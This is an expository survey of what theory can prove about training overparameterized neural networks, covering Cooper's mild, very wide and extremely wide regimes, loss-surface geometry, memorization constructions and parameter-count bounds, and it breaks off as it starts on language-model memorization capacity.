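# Mildly Overparameterized, Very Wide and Extremely Wide Neural Networks: What Theory Can Prove About Training in Each Regime

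## Networks, parameters and the loss surface

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means choosing the parameters so that the function reproduces a given set of examples. A computer starts from random values and repeatedly changes them slightly in a direction that should reduce the error. A network with more parameters than training examples is overparameterized, and many of the image classifiers studied in early work on the subject have tens of parameters per example.

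No known general theorem explains why this procedure works as well as it does. Most theorems about special cases assume a large network, and the larger the network is relative to its training set, the more one can prove about its training. Cooper (2020), in *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, sorted the cases into three regimes (mildly overparameterized, very wide and extremely wide) and remarked that theory is strongest in the regime furthest from practice.

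### What a network computes

Most of the theorems concern the plainest design, the fully connected network. It takes in a numbers, say the pixel values of an image, and returns b numbers, say a score for each possible label. In between it alternates two operations. One is an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The other is a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation, which acts on each entry separately. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), σ(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Written out, the network is

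f(x) = A_ℓ(σ(A_{ℓ−1}( … σ(A_1(x)) … ))),

where A_1, …, A_ℓ are the affine maps. Without the activations the whole chain would collapse into a single affine map.

The number ℓ of affine maps, or weight layers, is the depth. The ℓ − 1 vectors in the middle are the hidden layers, their entries are the neurons, and the number of neurons in a hidden layer is its width, m. (A "two-layer network" in this literature has one hidden layer.) The parameters are all the entries of the matrices and constant vectors. If every hidden layer has width m, their number is

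p = (a + 1)m + (ℓ − 2)(m + 1)m + (m + 1)b.

As the network widens, the middle term dominates and p grows like m² if there are two or more hidden layers. With one hidden layer, that term is zero, so p grows like m. For example, a network with 2,352 inputs, one hidden layer of 512 neurons and 10 outputs has 2,353 × 512 + 513 × 10 = 1,209,866 parameters.

Let the training set consist of n pairs (x_i, y_i), and write θ for the list of all p parameters. The squared loss adds up the squared errors:

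L(θ) = Σ ‖f_θ(x_i) − y_i‖², summed over i = 1, …, n.

The loss surface is the loss L as a function of the parameter vector θ, which has p dimensions. Where L is zero, the network interpolates, meaning it fits every training point exactly.

Gradient descent moves across this landscape by the rule θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇L(θ_t). The gradient ∇L points in the direction of steepest increase, and the step size η, or learning rate, sets how far each step goes. Practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a variant that needs less computation per step because it estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Each parameter's starting value is typically drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, a recipe that *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) includes in its list of basic ingredients. The randomness matters because if all the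 neurons in a layer started with identical weights, they would receive identical updates and remain copies of one another.

### Minima, saddles and flat directions

Gradient descent stops only at points where the gradient is zero, called critical points. Two functions on the plane show most of what can happen at such points. The function x² − y² has one critical point, the origin. The surface curves up along the x-axis and down along the y-axis, so the origin is a saddle point, neither a minimum nor a maximum. The function x² (with y free to vary) has a line of critical points, the y-axis. Each of them is a minimum, and moving along the axis does not change the function's value.

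The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. The surface curves up along directions with a positive eigenvalue, curves down along those with a negative eigenvalue, and is flat to second order along those with a zero eigenvalue. The Hessian of x² − y² has eigenvalues 2 and −2, and that of x² has eigenvalues 2 and 0. Higher-order terms can still matter when an eigenvalue is zero. For example, x² − y⁴ has the same Hessian at the origin as x², yet its origin is a saddle. Critical points with a zero eigenvalue are called degenerate, and they are harder to analyze. Cooper notes that gradient methods can escape efficiently from any saddle with a negative eigenvalue, but that little is known about which of the remaining saddles they can escape.

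A global minimum is a point where L takes its lowest value. A local minimum is a point where L is no higher than at any other point in some small neighbourhood, and it is spurious if L is higher there than at a global minimum. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. Every critical point of a convex function is a global minimum, so a convex function has no spurious local minima.

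*Optimization for deep learning* (Sun, 2019) reviews the classical guarantee for gradient descent. If the loss L is bounded below, its gradient satisfies ‖∇L(u) − ∇L(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ for all u and v, and the step size η is below 2/β, then the gradient tends to zero along the run. (For L = βx²/2, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηβ, so x shrinks only if η is below 2/β.) If L is also convex and has a minimum, the loss approaches its minimum value. If L is not convex, the theorem doesn't determine which kind of critical point the run approaches. The theorem also doesn't directly cover neural networks, because no single β works over their whole parameter space.

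Even the smallest possible network has a non-convex loss. Take one hidden neuron, no constant terms, the identity in place of σ, and one training example with x = 1 and y = 1. The loss is (1 − vw)². *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the same toy example. The global minima form the curve vw = 1, which includes the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The loss at their midpoint, the origin, is 1, so the loss is not convex. The origin is a saddle with eigenvalues 2 and −2. At (1, 1) the eigenvalues are 4 and 0, and the flat direction runs along the curve of minima. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) gives the general argument that a convex function has a convex set of minimizers, so a loss with a curved set of minimizers cannot be convex.

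In this toy model, gradient descent gets permanently stuck only if it starts at a point that leads exactly to the saddle. With the ReLU restored, the loss becomes (1 − v·max(w, 0))². When w is negative, the network outputs zero and the loss stays at 1 under small changes to the weights, so every such point is a spurious local minimum. If the initial w is drawn from a distribution symmetric about zero, gradient descent is stuck from the start half the time. Sun and colleagues show that, for one neuron and one example with x and y nonzero, the surface has no spurious local minima if and only if the activation is never zero at one of its own local maxima or minima. Strictly increasing activations meet this condition, but the ReLU does not.

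Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the squared loss is convex as a function of the network's predictions, but becomes non-convex as a function of the parameters because the predictions depend on them nonlinearly.

### Fitting random labels

Gradient descent could get stuck. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, early critics of neural networks, complained in the expanded edition of their book *Perceptrons* that researchers wrote as though this were rarely a serious problem. In practice it rarely was, at least for large networks. One possible explanation is that real data makes training easy, because images of cats, for example, share features that a network can learn.

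Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested what happens when that help is gone. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a class drawn at random. Then they trained several standard networks on the result without changing the learning rate or any other setting. Two of the networks, a small Inception and a small AlexNet, were convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small set of weights at many places in an image. The other two were fully connected, with hidden layers of 512 neurons. These are the results with explicit regularization (devices meant to discourage overfitting) turned off:

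| Network | Parameters p | p/n | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 33 | 85.75% | 100.0% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 28 | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 35 | 52.39% | 100.0% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 24 | 50.51% | 99.34% |

The networks trained on random labels necessarily did no better than chance on new images, about 10 percent. Training took longer than with true labels, but only by a small constant factor. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20 percent training accuracy on random labels, again without retuning. However, AlexNet failed to converge on random labels once Zhang and colleagues turned on weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

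The experiment became famous for its implications about generalization, meaning accuracy on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain the reasoning in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If training could reach only a simple class of functions, classical theory would explain the good test accuracy on true labels, but training error on random labels should then have been high, and it was not. Why the networks generalize is still an open question, separate from why training fits the data. Since training also fits random labels, an explanation of its success must hold for more or less arbitrary labels. Many of the theorems in this field therefore allow arbitrary labels and place conditions only on the inputs.

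### Size relative to data

If the labels are not the cause, the size of the network is an obvious candidate. Practitioners already knew that wide networks train better than narrow ones. An early theoretical result showed that, under mild conditions, every local minimum of a deep linear network (one with no activation function) is global. But Sun and colleagues observe that this result does not use overparameterization, so it cannot explain why wider networks train better.

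A larger network should also be easier to train because it may have a larger set of exact solutions. For a network with p parameters and one output, fitting n examples exactly means solving the n equations f_θ(x_i) = y_i in p unknowns (bn equations for b outputs). In linear regression with p ≥ n and inputs in general position, a solution exists for every choice of labels, and gradient descent with a suitable step size finds one because the loss is convex. An overparameterized network likewise has more unknowns than equations, and Zhao notes that there may then be a high-dimensional set of exact solutions.

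A network's equations are nonlinear, however, so the parameter count alone does not guarantee that training will succeed. The one-neuron ReLU example has two parameters, one training point and a whole curve of perfect solutions, yet training fails from half of the starting points. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) describes overparameterization as one of several lines of explanation. It appeals to theorists because they can quantify the excess and ask how large p or m must be, as a function of n, for a guarantee to hold.

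The answers are growth rates. A quantity is of order n if, as n increases, it stays between two fixed positive multiples of n, so 3n and 500n are both of order n. "Of order √n" is defined the same way. A quantity is polynomial in n if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁴, unlike 2ⁿ, which eventually outgrows every power. For n = 10,000, √n is 100, n² is 100 million, and n⁴ is 10¹⁶. The difference between √n and n matters here because two neighbouring hidden layers of width m have m² weights between them. A width of √n, or 100 in this example, is therefore enough for the number of parameters p to reach n.

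Growth rates ignore constant factors, and strictly speaking a single network does not have a growth rate. The one-hidden-layer network in the table has 24 parameters per image. Whether its parameter count is "of order n" depends on how we assume the network would grow with the training set.

### Existence, surface, dynamics

The observation that large networks fit their data bundles together three questions with different answers and different methods of proof.

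The existence question is whether any setting of the parameters fits the data perfectly. It does not involve training. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + a weights can match any labels on n distinct inputs. For CIFAR-10 that is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in their experiment. But their construction uses n hidden neurons, so it does not cover a network with only 512 hidden neurons.

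Even when a network has parameters that fit the data, its loss surface can contain spurious local minima, and making the network wider does not rule them out. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) constructs such minima for networks of any depth and width. Theorists have therefore looked for weaker properties that wide networks do have.

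The dynamics question is whether gradient descent reaches a perfect fit from a random start, and how long it takes. The shape of the loss surface doesn't settle this, because gradient descent may avoid spurious minima from typical starts, and degenerate saddles or long plateaus can delay training even when there are no spurious minima. For extremely wide networks, the dynamics can be followed without mapping the whole surface by using the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a small change in the parameters changes all the predictions at once.

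Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, trained one-hidden-layer ReLU networks to imitate a fixed "teacher" network with 17 hidden neurons. A student network with 17 or more neurons can copy the teacher exactly, but training does not always reach that copy. From 10,000 random starts, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) reached it 13.09 percent of the time with 17 neurons, 59.29 percent with 18, and 99.63 percent with 19. The failed runs ended at distinct loss levels, depending on how many student neurons had come to point against the teacher's. Once the student had 18 neurons, no runs ended at minima with one such neuron. A few runs still ended at minima with two or three when the student had 19, so the loss surface still had bad local minima at that width.

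The 99.63 percent figure is less reliable than it looks, because plain gradient descent succeeded only 77.50 percent of the time with 19 neurons in the same paper's separate comparison of training methods. The setting also differs from the one above. Huang and colleagues call a student overparameterized when it is wider than its teacher, and they average the loss over all possible Gaussian inputs, so there is no finite training set and no n to compare p with.

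## How the three regimes are defined

Cooper stated the classification for fully connected networks with the squared loss and a smooth, increasing activation that is zero at zero. The width m is a lower bound, so every hidden layer has at least m neurons. The regimes are:

- Mildly overparameterized: p is larger than n but only of order n. Cooper gives the corresponding width as order √n.
- Very wide: m is larger than n but still linear in n, so p grows like n².
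- Extremely wide: m grows as a polynomial in n. Many papers go further and let m tend to infinity.

Cooper ranks the three regimes from the most realistic and least understood to the least realistic and best understood. The mild regime comes first, as "the most realistic and hence most interesting". Very wide networks are somewhat wider than those used in practice, and extremely wide networks are far larger than any used in practice. Which regime practical networks fall into is an empirical question, and the answer may have changed since 2020.

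Wider regimes are better understood partly as a matter of logic. A theorem that assumes only p > n also covers networks with m > n, and one that assumes only m > n also covers m = n², so what is known can only grow as networks get wider. Cooper's substantive claim is that each step adds a lot. For the mild regime, Cooper could cite little beyond the dimension of the set of perfect fits, while for extremely wide networks there were already proofs that gradient descent reaches a perfect fit.

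### Counting the parameters

For hidden layers of equal width m, collecting powers of m in the parameter count gives

p = (ℓ − 2)m² + (ℓ + a + b − 1)m + b.

Now let n grow while a, b and ℓ stay fixed, with at least two hidden layers (ℓ ≥ 3). Every term is positive, so p is at least (ℓ − 2)m². Since m and 1 are both at most m², p is also at most Cm², where C = 2ℓ + a + 2b − 3. Together these bounds give

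p/C ≤ m² ≤ p/(ℓ − 2).

If p lies between two fixed multiples of n, then so does m², and m is of order √n. By the same bounds, m of order n means p of order n², and m of order n² means p of order n⁴.

For example, a network with a = 100 inputs, b = 1 output and two hidden layers, trained on n = 10,000 points, has ℓ = 3 and p = m² + 103m + 1.

| Width m | m in terms of n | Parameters p | p/n | Regime |
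|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | √n | 20,301 | 2.03 | Mildly overparameterized |
| 1,000 | n^(3/4) | 1,103,001 | 110 | No name |
| 20,000 | 2n | 402,060,001 | 40,206 | Very wide |
| 100,000,000 | n² | about 10¹⁶ | about 10¹² | Extremely wide |

In this example, p first exceeds n at width 61. At width 100, the term 103m is still slightly larger than m², because the first layer has as many weights as the middle one. The √n rule is only a rough guide for networks this small.

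The second column matters because the same width can fit more than one growth rule. When n = 10,000, a width of 20,000 is both 2n and n²/5,000, and the second rule places the network in an extremely wide family. Whether a theorem applies to a particular network depends on the constants in the theorem's width condition, which many theorems leave unspecified.

### Cases that fit badly

With one hidden layer, the m² term disappears and p = (a + b + 1)m + b. For one output and a large number of inputs, p then reaches n at a width of roughly n/a, not √n. Ge, Wang and Zhao (2019), in *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently*, therefore aim for a width of n/a with one hidden layer and √n with two. These widths are equal in the running example because a equals √n. They differ with a million training points and the same 100 inputs, where p first exceeds n at 9,804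 neurons for a single hidden layer and at 950 per layer for two.

If a is fixed, a network with one hidden layer can therefore meet the main conditions for both the mild and very wide regimes. In the running example, a hidden layer of 2n neurons gives the network 204n + 1 parameters. Its width exceeds n, which meets the very wide condition, and its parameter count is of order n, which meets the mild one. The regimes are cleanly separate only with two or more hidden layers.

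Some papers avoid the problem by working with the product am, where a is the input dimension and m is the width. This is roughly the number of parameters in a one-hidden-layer network. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025) defines an "overparametrization ratio" n/(am), where n is the number of training points. Confusingly, this ratio shrinks as overparameterization increases. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023) bases its mild regime on the condition am ≥ n. The width it requires depends heavily on the input dimension. If a is at least n, a constant number of neurons is enough for its main result. If a = 1, its theorems need a width of order n log n, which exceeds n.

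The number of outputs also matters. Fitting n points with b outputs each means solving bn equations, but Cooper's definition compares p with n. With 10 outputs instead of one, the running example has 21,210 parameters at width 100. That is about twice n, but there are 100,000 equations, which in general it cannot solve. It needs width 266 to have more parameters than equations. The one-hidden-layer network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had 24 parameters per image, but only 2.4 per equation. A classifier can label every image correctly without matching the target scores exactly, so perfect training accuracy requires less than solving every equation. A fixed b doesn't change any growth rate, but it can affect whether a particular network has enough parameters.

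Widths between √n and n have no name in Cooper's scheme. Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *The Quenching-Activation Behavior of the Gradient Descent Dynamics for Two-layer Neural Network*, divide networks with one hidden layer differently, leaving no gap. They call a network under-parametrized if its width m is below n/(a + 1), highly over-parametrized if m is much larger than n, and mildly over-parametrized in between.

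Ma and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the mild range covers more than one kind of training behaviour. They trained networks on 200 points with 19 inputs and compared each with a random feature model, in which the hidden weights stay frozen at their random starting values and only the output weights change. With 30 neurons, or 3n/(a + 1), the test error fell substantially after the network's path separated from that of the random feature model. With 150 neurons, or 0.75n, it levelled off soon after the separation. They could not say exactly where in the range the behaviour changes. They sorted the runs by a criterion they call subjective and used only made-up target functions.

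At the upper end, the word "polynomial" is imprecise. A linear function is a polynomial, so read literally, the definition makes every very wide network extremely wide too. The sensible reading is that m grows like a power of n higher than the first. That still excludes n log n, which grows faster than n but slower than n^1.01. It also groups very different sizes together. In the running example, n² is 100 million neurons per layer and n⁴ is 10¹⁶.

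Finally, some theorems need only one wide layer. One of Cooper's own results for very wide networks assumes only that the last hidden layer has at least n neurons. If the first hidden layer of the running example has 10 neurons and the second has 10,000, the network has 121,011 parameters, about 12 per training point. If the first layer stays at 10 neurons as n grows and the second has n neurons, then p = 12n + 1,011. This network is mildly overparameterized by parameter count, but it meets the width condition of Cooper's theorem for very wide networks.

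### Measuring against a teacher or the input dimension

Cooper measures a network's size against the number of training points. Other papers use the same adjectives on different scales, so a reader who assumes the wrong scale may think their results are much stronger or weaker than they are.

One of these scales is the width of a teacher network. Huang and colleagues used it, as do Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape of Shallow ReLU*, and n plays no part in either setting. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, measure width against the narrowest network that can reach zero loss. They call a network "mildly" overparameterized if it is a few neurons wider than that and "vastly" overparameterized if it is much wider. In one of their experiments, with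 a 4-neuron teacher, training from 50 random starts reached a global minimum only some of the time for students with 5 neurons, but consistently for students with 45.

The same network can be overparameterized on the teacher scale and underparameterized on the data scale. For example, a one-hidden-layer student with 45 neurons, 100 inputs and one output has 4,591 parameters. It is vastly overparameterized relative to a 4-neuron teacher, but with 10,000 training points it has less than half a parameter per point. It can still fit the labels perfectly, because the teacher does. When the labels are arbitrary, there is no small teacher to match, and the narrowest network that fits them generally has to grow with the training set, so theorems about arbitrary labels need the data scale.

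The word "mildly" can refer to either scale. Rong Ge has used it for p of order n, in the 2019 paper with Wang and Zhao, and for a student at least as wide as its teacher, in Zhou and Ge (2021), *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*.

A third group of papers compares the width with the input dimension a. The reason is clearest for one hidden layer with the activation σ(z) = z². If all the output weights are 1 and there are no constant terms, the network computes Σ(w_i · x)², where w_i is the weight vector of the i-th neuron. This sum equals xᵀZx, where Z = Σ w_i w_iᵀ is an a × a matrix whose rank is at most the width m. Each extra neuron therefore enlarges the set of functions the network can compute until m = a, after which the set stays the same.

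*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) therefore calls such a network overparameterized when it has more neurons than inputs. *The Nuclear Route* (2025) includes a matching result for training with a regularization penalty. Once m is at least a, the properties of the global minima no longer depend on the width, provided the penalty strength is adjusted accordingly.

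A quadratic network can have more weights than training points and still be unable to fit arbitrary labels. With 100 inputs and 200 neurons, it has 20,000 hidden weights, twice the number of training points in the running example. But those weights affect the output only through the matrix Z, which is symmetric and so has a(a + 1)/2 free entries for a inputs. For 100 inputs that is 5,050, too few to fit arbitrary labels on 10,000 points.

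Results on the input-dimension scale can be translated into Cooper's terms once we know how n grows with a. Martin and colleagues let m grow in proportion to a, and n in proportion to a². The network then has about am parameters, so p is of order n, as in the mild regime. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, study the same scaling in networks with one or more hidden layers and call it "near interpolation". They use "proportional regime" for networks in which m and n both grow in proportion to a, which makes p of order n², as in Cooper's very wide regime. Martin and colleagues instead use "proportional regime" for networks with a fixed number of hidden neurons, where n and a grow together.

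### Labels in other papers

Even on the data scale, the labels often reflect what earlier theorems required. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, proved that gradient descent fits a one-hidden-layer network with a smooth activation once p is of order n², under conditions on the data. With 100 inputs and 10,000 training points, that means about a million neurons, ignoring the theorem's constant. This width is "moderate" only compared with the larger widths in earlier proofs. The same year, *Nearly Minimal Over-Parametrization of Shallow Neural Networks* (2019) reduced the requirement to p of order n for a modified, weighted form of gradient descent.

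The table translates the main labels on the data and input-dimension scales. Labels on the teacher scale have no fixed translation, because the teacher's size need not depend on n.

| Label | Used by | Condition | Cooper's regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly overparametrized | Ge and colleagues | p a constant factor above n | Mild |
| Nearly minimal | *Nearly Minimal Over-Parametrization of Shallow Neural Networks* | p of order n | Mild |
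| Near interpolation | Barbier and colleagues | m of order a, n of order a² | Mild, if p > n |
| Proportional regime | Barbier and colleagues | m and n of order a | Very wide, if m > n |
| Highly overparametrized | Ge and colleagues | m > n in each layer | Very wide or extremely wide |
| Moderate | Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | p of order n², one hidden layer | Extremely wide, unless a grows like n |
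| Very wide | Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | m polynomially large in n | Extremely wide |
| Extremely overparameterized | Karhadkar and colleagues | m at least of order n² | Extremely wide |
| Ultra wide | Barbier and colleagues | m much larger than n | Extremely wide |

One recent use of "mildly" doesn't fit in any row. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to every width from order log n up to nearly 2^(n/2), for networks with one hidden layer and inputs that are all at right angles to one another. For 10,000 training points, that range runs from about nine neurons, ignoring constant factors, to nearly 10¹⁵⁰⁵. The lower end can be so small because n perpendicular inputs need at least n dimensions, so even one neuron has at least n weights. The upper end counts as mild by comparison with earlier work on the paper's question,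 which is which perfect fit training finds. An earlier proof that training finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights needed a number of neurons exponential in n.

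## How many parameters are needed to fit the data

Fix the inputs x_1, …, x_n and consider the map that takes a parameter vector to the list of the network's outputs on them:

F(θ) = (f_θ(x_1), …, f_θ(x_n)).

F maps a p-dimensional space to a bn-dimensional space. Parameters with zero loss exist exactly when the list of labels (y_1, …, y_n) is in the image of F.

### Fewer than bn parameters

If F is smooth and p < bn, almost no list of real-valued labels can be fit exactly. With one parameter and two training points, for example, F traces a curve in the plane as the parameter varies. A smooth curve has no area, so a randomly chosen pair of labels almost certainly misses it. Sard's theorem extends this to any number of dimensions by showing that the values of F form a set of zero volume whenever p < bn. Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized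 Deep Learning Networks*, state this limit for generic training data, meaning all data outside an exceptional set of zero volume.

The ReLU has a corner at zero, so F isn't smooth for ReLU networks, but *Approximation in shift-invariant spaces with deep ReLU neural networks* (2020) proves that they also need p ≥ bn to interpolate arbitrary real data. The bound requires F to have some regularity beyond continuity, because a continuous curve can fill an entire square.

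The bound is necessary but not sufficient. The quadratic network with 100 inputs and 20,000 hidden weights has p > bn and still cannot fit most labels. To show that about bn parameters are enough, we need an example of a network of that size that can fit the data.

### About n parameters are enough

The simplest construction has one hidden layer of n neurons. Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, gives a version that covers the ReLU. Every neuron has the same input weights, given by a direction along which all the inputs have different positions. With the inputs numbered in order along this direction, the constants are set so that neuron j outputs zero on the first j − 1 points and a positive number from point j onwards. Only neuron 1 is active at x_1, so some value of its output weight fits y_1. Neurons 1 and 2 are active at x_2, and with the first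 output weight fixed, some value of the second fits y_2. Continuing in this way fits every label.

In the running example (100 inputs, one output and 10,000 training points), a network of this width has 1,020,001 parameters, about 100 per point. Most of these are redundant, because every neuron has the same 100 input weights.

Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, need only 4⌈n/a⌉ ReLU neurons for arbitrary real labels. They extend a 1988 construction by Eric Baum for yes-or-no labels. The inputs must be in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than a of them. Split the points into batches of a. Some hyperplane u·x = c passes through all the points in a batch and misses all the others. Now combine two neurons as follows:

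[σ((u + δv)·x − c) − σ(u·x − c)] / δ.

If δ is small enough, this equals v·x at the training points where u·x > c and zero at those where u·x < c. Subtracting a pair with c slightly raised from one with c slightly lowered gives a function that equals v·x on the batch and zero at every other training point. The vector v has as many entries (a) as the batch has equations v·x_i = y_i, which is enough to solve them. Adding the functions for all the batches fits every training point. The running example needs 400 neurons and 40,801 parameters, about four per training point.

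The weights in this construction are large because it divides by a small δ. Bubeck and colleagues measure a network's total weight by multiplying the size of each neuron's output weight by the length of its input weight vector (including the constant), then summing over all neurons. For random inputs on a sphere and random labels of ±1, their construction has a total weight of order n²/√a or more, whereas the minimum needed to fit such data is of order √n. Another construction in the paper comes close to that minimum with roughly n/a neurons, but it fits the data only approximately.

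The assumption of general position matters for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose all n inputs lie on a line, evenly spaced, with labels alternating between −1 and 1. Along the line, the output of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with m hidden neurons has at most m + 1 straight pieces, and fitting these labels takes at least n − 1. So the network needs at least n − 2 hidden neurons, whatever the input dimension.

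This argument comes from Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, who also show that a second hidden layer removes the problem. Two hidden ReLU layers of width 2√n can fit any n distinct inputs with any labels between −1 and 1. Their construction is easier to follow with the hard-tanh activation, which leaves numbers between −1 and 1 alone and clips everything else to −1 or 1. Two ReLU neurons can reproduce one hard-tanh neuron. For 10,000 points, take two layers of 100 hard-tanh neurons:

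1. Project the inputs onto a line, sort them, and cut them into 100 consecutive groups of 100. Tune each first-layer neuron to one group, so that it gives the points in its group distinct values between −1 and 1 and clips all the others.
2. Assign to each second-layer neuron one point from every group, 100 points in all. It has 100 incoming weights and a constant, so it can satisfy the 100 equations that give these points their correct labels, with one degree of freedom to spare. Use that freedom to make the weights so large that the neuron clips every other point to −1 or 1.
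3. Add up the second layer. Each point receives its label from one neuron and ±1 from each of the other 99. Yun and colleagues arrange the signs so that these 99 terms always add up to 1, which the output layer subtracts.

In the running example, the ReLU version has width 200 and 60,601 parameters, about six per data point. For b outputs, the product of the two widths must be 4bn, which again matches the dimension count up to a constant factor.

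The alternating labels also give a lower limit for two hidden layers. Two ReLU layers of width m produce at most 2m² + m + 1 pieces along a line, so a network of width 70 can't fit 10,000 such points, even though it has 12,111 parameters. Having more parameters than training points therefore doesn't guarantee that a network can fit every dataset, even with one output and the ReLU.

Threshold neurons, which output only 0 or 1, are harder to work with because they discard the strength of the incoming signal. In *Memory capacity of neural networks with threshold and ReLU activations*, Vershynin (2020) proved that networks of threshold neurons, ReLU neurons or a mixture can memorize yes-or-no labels for n points at any depth, given a constant times n(log n)⁵ weights, not counting the first two weight layers. The inputs must be unit vectors that are not too close together, and no layer can be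 exponentially narrow. Random layers first spread the inputs out until they are almost perpendicular, so that one weight vector can encode many labels with little interference. This nearly settles a question Baum asked in 1988, but the result describes how the number of weights grows with n, and the factor (log n)⁵ is already about 66,000 for 10,000 points.

Chen and Moore give explicit formulas for networks that fit the data perfectly. They assume that the input dimension a is larger than the number of training points n, that every hidden layer has width a, that there are no more than a outputs, and that the data are generic. The activation only has to be smoothly invertible near one point. Starting from the labels, they invert one layer at a time until only a linear regression in the first layer remains, which has an exact solution because a > n. They point out that linear regression could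 have fitted the data without any hidden layers. Each hidden layer has more than n² weights, so the theorem is little help in finding how small a network can be.

### Packing labels into the digits of the weights

Classification labels can require fewer than bn parameters. Yun and colleagues prove that one hidden layer of 4n/a + 4b ReLU neurons can fit any classification of points in general position, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. For CIFAR-10 with 2,352 inputs, that is 126 neurons and 297,748 parameters, although there are 500,000 equations. (The network that Zhang and colleagues trained had 512 neurons, so it had room for any labels if the images are in general position, which a little random noise would ensure.)

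Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, fit n points with far fewer parameters, roughly √n if we ignore logarithmic factors. They assume that the labels come from a finite set, the inputs lie in a ball and are at least a distance δ apart, and a is at most of order √n. The network is only 12 neurons wide but roughly √n layers deep.

The network stores many labels in one weight. For example, it can store the labels 1, 0, 1, 1 as the number eleven, which is 1011 in binary. The network first projects the inputs onto a line and stretches it until the points are at least 2 apart, so that rounding down gives each point a different whole number as its address. It then divides the points into about √n groups of about √n. For each group it stores two long integers, one containing the addresses strung together and the other the labels. Given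 an input, the network looks up the two integers for its group. The remaining layers read one address after another, extracting the digits by repeatedly applying a tent-shaped function, and output the label next to the matching address. All the groups share these layers, so about √n weights for storage and √n for reading are enough.

This doesn't contradict dimension counting. When p < n, the set of values of F has zero volume in n-dimensional space. But there are only 2ⁿ possible lists of yes-or-no labels, and a surface of zero volume, or even a curve, can pass through any finite set of points. For real-valued labels, Vardi and colleagues fit the data to within an error ε by dividing the range into about 1/ε classes. Their parameter count grows with log(1/ε), so it increases without bound as ε goes to 0.

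A network of fixed design with p parameters of B bits each has 2^(pB) possible settings. Fitting every yes-or-no labelling of n points takes at least 2ⁿ different settings, so pB ≥ n. With √n parameters, each one needs at least √n bits. Vardi and colleagues prove a bound of this kind and show that it is nearly tight, since for B up to √n, roughly n/B parameters of about B bits are enough. At a fixed precision of 16 bits, p must be at least n/16, which is again of order n. Even with unlimited precision, p cannot fall below order √n, because a classical bound limits how many points a ReLU network can label in every possible way.

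The saving also depends on depth. With L layers, the construction needs roughly n/L parameters, and no construction can do much better. If the depth stays fixed as n grows, as in Cooper's regimes, the minimum is of order n up to logarithmic factors, even for yes-or-no labels. In *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, Yang and Yang (2026) let both width and depth vary. They find that the squared width times the squared depth must be about n, again up to logarithmic factors, when δ shrinks no faster than a power of n.

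If the points are much closer together than that, their addresses become too long. Siegel (2023) proved in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* that order n parameters are necessary once δ is exponentially small in n. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) shows that transformers, the networks behind current language models, also need order n parameters, up to logarithms, to memorize certain sets of n strings, even if they can write out intermediate steps.

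### Bits per parameter in trained language models

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information trained networks store in practice. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers, with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. The probabilities a trained model assigns to the strings determine how many bits are needed to encode them using the model. Because the strings have no pattern to learn, the saving compared with 704 bits per string is the amount memorized. The researchers trained each model on larger and larger datasets until the total amount memorized stopped rising, and took the maximum as the model's capacity.

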